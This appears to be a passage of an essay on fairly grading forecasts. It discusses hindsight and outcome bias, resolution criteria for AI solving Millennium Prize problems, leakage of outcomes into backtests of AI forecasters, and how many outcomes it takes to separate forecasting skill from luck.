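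In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can ever break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that they found a case involving a stretched vortex where the equations do break down. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts.

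A question writer also has to decide whether a partial solution counts. For example, the Yang–Mills problem, from particle physics, asks for a proof that a certain kind of quantum theory is mathematically well defined and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

The table shows how the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results stood in early December under five possible wordings. The last column shows how a proof of only one part of Yang–Mills would count.

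| What must happen by 31 December 2026 | Riemann | Navier–Stokes | One part of Yang–Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves at least a major part of a problem, with or without human help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI helps to produce a computer-checked solution to a whole problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI solves a whole problem with no mathematical ideas from the people running it | Disputable | Probably yes | No |
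| A peer-reviewed journal publishes a whole solution found by AI, with or without human help | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | No | No | No |

The bottom row is "no" rather than "not yet" because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge released it, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028. The institute can change its rules, but it defends the principles behind them and the value of not rushing in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026; in Greek as *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*).

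The rules also require a complete solution, so a proof of one part of Yang–Mills would not qualify. For Navier–Stokes, a proof either that the equations can break down or that they can't would qualify.

The human share of the work is harder to settle. Even a clairvoyant who could list which ideas came from Alpöge and which came from Claude would have to decide whether choosing the approach counts as a mathematical idea. To avoid this problem, Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires that AI be credited as the principal solver. But Alpöge announced that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", which doesn't establish who the principal solver was. Earlier human work may also deserve credit, and the Clay Institute's rules allow part of a prize to go to the author of a crucial earlier insight.

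Similar questions on the forecasting sites also differ in ways that are easy to miss. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Two Manifold markets have titles that differ only in capitalization. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the year the qualifying paper first becomes public, even as a preprint, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the year of the peer-reviewed paper. If a preprint of a qualifying proof appears in 2026 and a journal publishes it in 2028, the answer will be 2026 in the first market and 2028 in the second.

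Both markets also accept an "officially accepted" submission to the Clay Institute in place of a journal paper, but under its rules, the institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly. Requiring a peer-reviewed paper by the solver would have excluded the only solution for which the institute has awarded a Millennium Prize. Grigori Perelman, who solved the Poincaré conjecture, began posting his proof online in 2002 and never submitted it to a journal. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, more than seven years after he first posted his work (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

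A forecaster who gave the 2026 question a 10% chance in January would get a Brier score of 0.81 if a computer-checked solution is enough, and 0.01 if the institute has to award the prize.

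## How knowing the outcome distorts the grade

Whether a forecast was foolish depends on what people could have known when it was made, which is hard to reconstruct afterward. Suppose a forecaster in January gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem during 2026. If AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis that year, the forecast might look foolish in December even if it was reasonable given what people could have known in January.

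Knowing the outcome can distort anything the grader has to judge, such as what a vague comment meant, what probability its author had in mind, or how much foresight it took to write. It can't distort a Brier score, because the formula uses only the stated probability and what happened.

### A war in Nepal

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiments on hindsight bias are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and fought in mountains that suited them. The British suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

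One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence about how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then used the passage to estimate how likely each ending had been.

| Ending | Readers who saw no ending | Readers who saw this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
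| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four episodes. Reading that something had happened raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

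Some of this could be sensible, because an outcome is evidence. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won might decide that mountain fighting mattered more than they had thought. So in a second experiment Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than before. But the effect was uneven. Students who had to ignore a British victory gave it a 30% chance, almost the same as those who had never read of one.

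In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. A grader who asks whether a forecaster should have seen something coming has much the same task.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect, but it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, which are closer to what a grader of forecasts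 judges.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find it, though they also differed in examining depressive symptoms. A grader should therefore expect hindsight to bias judgments on average, without assuming it has distorted any particular one.

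### What forecasters remember saying

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied people's memories of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence gives the number of participants as 119. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the researchers asked the same people to recall their forecasts.

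When people thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. When they thought it hadn't happened, they remembered giving it a lower one. Someone who gave the Mao meeting a 30% chance and later remembered saying 60% would have calculated their Brier score as 0.16 instead of 0.49.

The forecasters had been too quick to call events very unlikely, and many of those events took place. But when they later recalled their forecasts, almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely had happened. Anyone grading the remembered forecasts would have missed this overconfidence, which was the mistake the forecasters most needed to correct.

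### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing the outcome can distort a grade even when the grader also knows the odds. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Some students read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. Students rated the thinking behind such decisions more highly when the result was good, although they understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked agreed that the result shouldn't affect the rating.

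Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias because the risk was printed on the page, so the students did not have to reconstruct it.

When a forecast fails, the two biases reinforce each other. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens. Hindsight bias makes 20% look too low, and outcome bias makes the reasoning behind it look poor. When a forecast succeeds, the biases work against each other, because hindsight bias makes the event look obvious while outcome bias makes the forecaster look wise. Hindsight bias probably has more effect when the grader asks whether the event was hard to foresee, and outcome bias when the grader asks whether the forecaster reasoned well.

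### Lessons that are too simple

In spring 1974, the Oregon State Penitentiary gave an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner, and he fled. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he couldn't be trusted. In *Hindsight*, Fischhoff (1974) observes that the only lesson the warden could take from that judgment was not to give passes to prisoners who are visibly about to escape. A more useful lesson was that nobody can predict very well what prisoners on leave will do, and that the prison should redesign its scheme with this in mind, for example by using statistics to identify risky prisoners.

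Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, give an explanation from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many results. Looking back, they start from the one result that occurred and trace it to one or a few causes, which leaves little room for chance. Forecasters who expected AI to take longer than it did to reach a certain score on a mathematics test might conclude that they should always expect faster progress, but that rule would have led them to expect driverless cars too early.

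Knowing an outcome also makes people too sure that it will happen again. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who read the result of an experiment were more confident that it would recur than people who only imagined getting that result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

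Hindsight is still useful for deciding what to do next. Roese and Vohs give the example of a tumour that is clear on a recent X-ray but invisible on an earlier one. The doctor now treating the patient should use the recent image, but a court shouldn't use it to decide what the first doctor ought to have seen.

### "I was almost right"

Forecasters who have been wrong often have an explanation ready. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from experts on politics and economics and went back to the experts after the dates had passed. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes seven defences they used when their forecasts were wrong.

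| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast never arose | The forecast named those conditions in advance |
| An outside shock upset everything | The forecast excluded such shocks in advance |
| It almost happened | The forecaster treats narrow successes as near failures |
| I was wrong only on timing | The forecaster becomes less confident as time passes |
| Politics is too unpredictable to forecast | The forecaster said so beforehand and gave cautious probabilities |
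| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster is defending a precaution, not a probability |
| Something unlikely happened | It happens about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply |

The experts used these defences much more after failed predictions than after successful ones. Some of those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. People who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the independence side lost by about one percentage point.

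The Quebec vote was close. But if those who predicted a break-up were nearly right, then those who predicted that Canada would hold together were nearly wrong, and they should admit it. Forecasters who give probabilities can also get credit for a near miss by saying in advance that the vote will be close, which someone who gave independence a 95% chance chose not to do. That forecaster got a Brier score of 0.90, while someone who gave it 45% got 0.20.

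Most events leave no vote count to show how close they came to turning out differently. Fischhoff points out that if somebody puts the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%, no one can prove them wrong. Since no such war happened, the only estimate we can rule out is 100%.

The timing defence matters most for technology, because the right idea often arrives at the wrong time. Kurzweil's grade of "essentially correct" for predictions that were a couple of years late is one version of it. Suppose that one expert gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving in any given year and another gives it 1%. An observer who starts out finding them equally credible, and then sees ten years pass without the technology, should give the first expert's view a probability of

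$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10}+0.99^{10}} \approx 0.28$$

After twenty years it falls to 0.13. After ten years, the first expert can fairly say that the theory may still be right, but not that the delay is irrelevant.

### Grading 930 old discussions for $58

In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model grade decade-old discussions on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, explains that he sent GPT-5.1 each of the 30 front-page articles from every day of December 2015, 930 in all, with their comments. The run took about an hour and cost about $58. The model also had a web browser, according to the project's front page, *HN Time Capsule*.

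A single prompt told the model to summarise the discussion, research what had happened since, give awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and finally grade individual people, with example grades from A+ to F. By the time the model graded anyone, it had already written an account of the outcome. Fischhoff's students also knew the outcome, but he asked some of them to set it aside, which the prompt did not ask the model to do.

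The model also chose which comments to grade. Karpathy didn't define a prediction or tell the model to quote one, and the comments rarely included a date or a probability. The project's *Hall of Fame* ranks commenters by average grade and prints the model's reasons. It includes an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War and a B+ for recommending *Still Alice*, a story about Alzheimer's disease. Someone who had only submitted an article got a C, with a note that there was "no visible prediction". These grades reward people for knowing things, or just for taking part, so the averages don't measure foresight alone.

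Even when a comment made a prediction, the model had no baseline to compare it with. It gave an A+ to a commenter who said JavaScript would remain the main language for programs that run in web browsers. Another A+ comment included a prediction that AES, a standard encryption method, would stay safe for decades, though only one decade has passed. Someone who predicted that nothing would change would have earned much of the same praise.

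The ranking used what Karpathy calls an "imdb-style" score, which pulls averages based on few grades towards the overall mean. But the commenter in sixth place had only three grades, two of them for remarks made on the same day about the messaging app Telegram. The discussions also included usernames, so the model may have given higher grades to commenters whose names it recognised.

Karpathy wanted an interesting way to read old discussions, and thought that people could train themselves to predict better by studying them. The project is good for that. To find out who had foresight, somebody would have to split the job into stages:

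1. Extract every statement about the future, in its exact words, without looking up what happened. A model trained on text up to 2025 already knows much of the answer, so a model trained only on text from before December 2015 would be a better choice.
2. Turn each statement into a dated claim. Readers who don't know the outcome estimate the probability its author had in mind, and the probability that a well-informed person would have given it in 2015. The second figure is the baseline.
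3. Give the claim, without the username, to a separate grader who finds out whether it came true.
4. Subtract the author's Brier score from the baseline's.

The last step changes who gets the credit. Suppose a commenter was 95% sure that a popular language would survive, when most informed people would have said 93%. If it survives, the commenter beats the baseline by 0.002. A commenter who gives 60% to something that informed people put at 15% beats the baseline by 0.56 if it happens.

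Fischhoff's method could also show how much hindsight affects a model's grades. A researcher could take obscure discussions, give the model the real outcome in some runs and an invented one in others, and check whether it grades comments that made no predictions differently.

### Forecasters that have already seen the answer

In tests of AI forecasters, the forecaster itself may have access to the outcome. Researchers often run backtests, which use events that have already happened, to avoid waiting months or years for results. A backtest is fair only if the answer is missing from both the model's training data and its search results.

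The simplest precaution is to tell the model to ignore later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models, including GPT-5.1, to use only what was known before January 2023. They compared 201 questions settled before any model's training data ended with 276 settled after every model's training data had ended. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. When Fischhoff asked his students to ignore the outcome, about 85% of the effect of knowing it remained, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

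The newer questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions from after both models' training data ended.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal leaked knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models.

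A small leak is enough to spoil a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves an honest forecast $p_0$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $o$. The squared error becomes

$$(1-w)^2\,(p_0-o)^2$$

Suppose a model that doesn't know the outcome gives 40% to an event that happened. Its squared error is 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Similarly, the average probability that Fischhoff's students gave to a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. That is about a third of the way to certainty, but it is enough to cut the squared error by 58%.

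Search engines also leak, even with a filter meant to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected pages for about 390 settled questions, with the filter set to each question's opening date.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained a major clue from after the date | 71% | 81% |
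| gave away the answer | 41% | 55% |

Many sites update a page without changing its date. One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but since updated with launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article shown beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch.

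El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google searches had returned the answer. When the model saw only pages with no leaked information, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. When it saw pages containing major clues or the answer itself, its score was 0.108. The team chose these questions because their search results leaked the answer, so the average backtest is probably inflated by less. Still, the false improvement is many times larger than the differences researchers usually look for between forecasters.

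The choice of questions can give away answers too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher in 2025 includes it in a set of questions whose answers are already known, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. When researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, they can include ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One was whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit.

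Researchers have tried several ways to prevent leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection, including the date filter, a second model that looks for leaks and a block on the sites that settle the questions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, go further and check each factual claim in a model's reasoning. On 1,942 older questions, 5–13% of the reasoning behind three search-equipped models' forecasts used information from after the supposed date. Checking every claim and discarding the late ones cut that share by 83–89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This removes late information that a model writes down, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that some knowledge affects the forecast without appearing in the text.

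It is also hard to tell from the scores whether a test has leaked. The usual check is to see whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's data ended. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, as they would if the answers had leaked. But a model's information about the world is also more current just after training than a year later, which produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie proved that no number of scores can separate the two explanations without outside information, such as results from a similar model that could not have had access to the answers.

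Paleka and colleagues regard forecasts of events that haven't happened yet as the best test, but researchers then have to wait for the results.

### Remedies for human graders

A dated record solves the problem of misremembered forecasts, but it may do less to reduce the feeling of having known all along. Many scientists now preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, found no sign that preregistering reduces this bias. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, the correlation between preregistering a study and later calling its results expected was −0.01. The researchers chose whether to preregister, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. Even if a record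 doesn't change how forecasters feel, it lets other people check the forecast.

Precise criteria written in advance leave hindsight little to act on, but they can't show whether the forecaster reasoned well or was lucky.

Hiding the author's name protects against favouritism, and would have stopped Kurzweil from knowing which predictions were his own. It doesn't prevent hindsight bias, because the grader still knows what happened. To judge the reasoning fairly, the grader must not know the outcome either. A court could have radiologists examine the disputed X-ray among a batch of others, without telling them which patient later fell ill. Judges could grade obscure forecasts the same way, using evidence from the time and a mix of events that happened and events that didn't. This is impossible for famous outcomes, because every available judge has already heard, for example, whether AI learned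 to write software.

The remaining option is to ask graders to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs consider this consistently effective. In one experiment, physicians who knew a patient's diagnosis gave a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, which weakens the case, though they pooled many different methods. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who have to think of ten find it difficult and may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable.

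## How many outcomes it takes to recognise skill

An unbiased, fully informed grader can determine whether each forecast on a list came true and still not know whether the forecaster is skilled. One outcome is little evidence of whether a stated probability was right, and judging a forecaster usually takes more outcomes than people expect.

### Seventy per cent against sixty

Bosse and colleagues use the example of telling a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Suppose that every event in a series really has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% each time and a rival says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain per question is

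$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

Luck easily hides a gain this small. The result of one question swings by 0.20 depending on the outcome, which gives a standard deviation of $0.20\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.092$, about nine times the average gain. Over $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the average gain (the typical size of its chance error) is $0.092/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers often treat a gap as real once it reaches two standard errors, which here requires

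$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

Even with 340 questions, the gap will fall short of two standard errors in about half of such contests, because that is only the number at which the *expected* gap reaches the threshold. The grader needs about 680 questions for an 80% chance of reaching it.

The better forecaster usually takes the lead well before that. Of these two forecasts, the one closer to the observed frequency scores better, so the 60% forecaster leads whenever fewer than 65% of the events happen.

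| Independent questions | Chance that the worse forecaster scores better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 340 | 2% |

In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the worse forecaster is off by $\delta$, the number of questions needed is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many outcomes. This helps explain why people who run forecasting contests quote such different figures. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. For events with a 70% chance, the formula implies that 100 questions can reveal an error of about 18 percentage points,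 and 1,000 questions an error of about 6.

Skill was also hard to detect in a simulation where the questions had different probabilities, as real ones do. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with rivals whose forecasts contained random errors. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

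A long-range forecaster who makes ten forecasts a year, each for ten years ahead, would need about 44 years to collect 340 results.

### When questions share a cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox. If the strain spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it didn't, most would be no. A forecaster who guessed right about the spread would do well on most of the 15 questions despite having made only one good guess.

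Suppose that questions come in groups of $m$, and that outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$. The number of questions needed is then multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With groups of ten, a correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement from about 340 questions to about 640, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 1,240.

It is worse when a single cause affects the whole set. If every pair of questions has a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ questions are worth only

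$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of just 0.05, a million questions are worth no more than 20. Many AI forecasts may be like this, because they all depend partly on how fast AI improves in general. Someone who expected rapid progress and got it will have been right about exams, coding and mathematics together, and a grader can't tell from that one period whether they understood AI or were simply optimistic.

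Metaculus deals with correlation by giving related questions less weight. In a group of $N$ logically related questions, each counts as $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$ of a question, so three related questions count as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus accepts that reasonable people could choose other weights, and the choice affects rankings. Reweighting one of its tournaments for AI forecasters moved an entrant that had answered more than 100 questions from 18th place to 36th.

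Correlation between outcomes can be hard to see from the questions. Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of their questions on the same topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as being about completely different things. But a single government shutdown could still delay dozens of decisions that seem unrelated.

### Easy forecasts and hard ones

A long record of independent successes may be weak evidence of skill if the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. Tetlock's early studies offered fixed sets of answers, so he could use a "dart-throwing chimp" that picked at random as a baseline, but old technology forecasts rarely allow such a comparison.

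The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of the analytics firm Bryce, made the largest attempts to grade such forecasts, for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group's first study checked 310 forecasts against later events. A 2012 extension took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055.

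Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

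The team counted a forecast as successful if it missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts alone. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) graded 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, and found that 35% succeeded. The technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, more than twice the earlier 14%, even though Mullins had worked on both studies and used the same 30% rule. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. In Mullins's sample, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA report on space succeeded, compared with only 16% of those in a 1964 report from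 the research organisation RAND.

### How much better than guessing?

Mullins compared the forecasts with a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. To get this figure, she assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period and averaged over forecasts of 1 to 36 years. But her sample contained no forecasts shorter than ten years, and the 30% rule makes long forecasts easier to get right by luck. The window for success is seven years for a ten-year forecast and 16 years for a 25-year forecast. The last column applies her method to forecasts of typical lengths.

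| Length of forecast | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 17% (for 15 years) |
| Over 20 years | 36% | 27% (for 25 years) |

Mullins concluded that accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people were forecasting. The success rate stayed flat as forecasts looked further ahead, but its lead over random guessing shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 9. This is only suggestive, because there were just 47 ten-year forecasts and the model of guessing is crude. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess models in either study convincing.

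Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, but her test can't show this. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then checked whether the data contradicted that assumption. After she removed outliers, forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data are therefore consistent with experts being slightly better or slightly worse than guessers. Forecasts based on trends or models clearly beat 21%.

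Even the finding that trends beat experts rests on few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND report, all the qualitative trend forecasts from one NASA report, and all the quantitative ones from three documents. Forecasts in the same report share authors, assumptions and a historical period, so 61 forecasts from one document provide much less evidence than 61 independent ones.

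Mullins suspected that the graders had misread some of the forecasts they marked as failures. For example, the RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The graders took this to describe the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded a miss of 42 years.

Which forecasts get scored can also bias a record. Mullins's team could check only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and that 57% may not be typical. Open Philanthropy similarly warns that its scored forecasts are not a random sample of those its staff made.

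### War in 2020 and three novelists

Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten Army experts graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right, and the average accuracy was 76%. Kott and Perconti repeated the figure in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) as evidence that long-term forecasts can guide military research.

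The experts counted a technology as available if someone, in any advanced country, had successfully tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020. A forecast could succeed however early the technology arrived, whereas under the 30% rule it fails if the technology arrives too early. Kott and Perconti also turned statements such as "X may be available if research goes well" into plain predictions that X would be available. They excluded vague statements and didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. The experts graded the forecasts by 2018, so they had to judge in advance what would happen in the last two years.

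The study has no baseline, and some of the forecasts were easy. One was that a tank would fire laser-guided munitions, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Some forecasts also contradicted each other, so one of each pair was likely to be right whatever happened. For example, one forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no laser weapons would be available on ground or air platforms.

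If the 81 forecasts were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. So the study supports the claim that most of these forecasts described things that came to exist, but it doesn't show that the forecasters knew more than an informed reader of the time. Comparing forecasts within the list is more informative, because the same experts graded all of them. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87%, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's panel had found a similar advantage for computing, as had Fye and colleagues.

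| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over 10 years ahead | Right date, within 30% | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, 10 or more years ahead | Right date, within 30% | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology for 2020 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a less formal set of predictions to answer people who dismiss long-range forecasts of AI. The research firm Arb scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, mostly about events at least 30 years away. Karnofsky reported in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) that Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use phone screens to study documents and read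 passages from books. Clarke had a similar success rate with less impressive predictions, and Heinlein's was closer to 35%.

Karnofsky's verdict that this record looks "fine" depends on how hard the predictions were, which he had to judge in hindsight. A writer whose predictions come true half the time is remarkable if an informed reader would have given each a 10% chance, but has shown no more skill than that reader if the reader would have given each a 50% chance. The ranking of the three writers is also uncertain. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 35% one at two standard errors takes about 85 independent predictions from each writer, even if all the predictions were equally difficult.

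Dan Luu, who had graded Kurzweil's predictions harshly, reached the opposite verdict. In *Futurist predictions*, he took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself, and judged their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Both men studied famous people, some of whom may be famous partly because a prediction came true.

Karnofsky thought it somewhat unfair to compare novelists with people who forecast AI today, because the novelists put much less work into their predictions. But these records can't show whether extra work improves forecasts over 30 years. Luu was interested in methods because hardly anyone now making such forecasts has a long-range record to examine.

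### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from past forecasts how far to trust Open Philanthropy's own. He concluded that they taught him little, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1983 said that large corporate farms would not account for "a significant number of farms".
2. Graders can't always find the facts. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources his contractors found had no figures for that exact year.
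3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities.
4. There is usually no baseline, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.
6. Few studies can show *why* some forecasts did better. Researchers didn't assign methods to forecasters at random, so a method may look good because people used it on easier questions.
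7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones a reader cares about. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their questions quickly and often had no past frequencies to rely on, unlike the forecasters in Tetlock's carefully designed studies.

More data would help with few of these problems. A grader still couldn't measure calibration with a thousand more vague forecasts that lack probabilities, and would learn little about methods from a thousand more forecasts taken from the same few reports.

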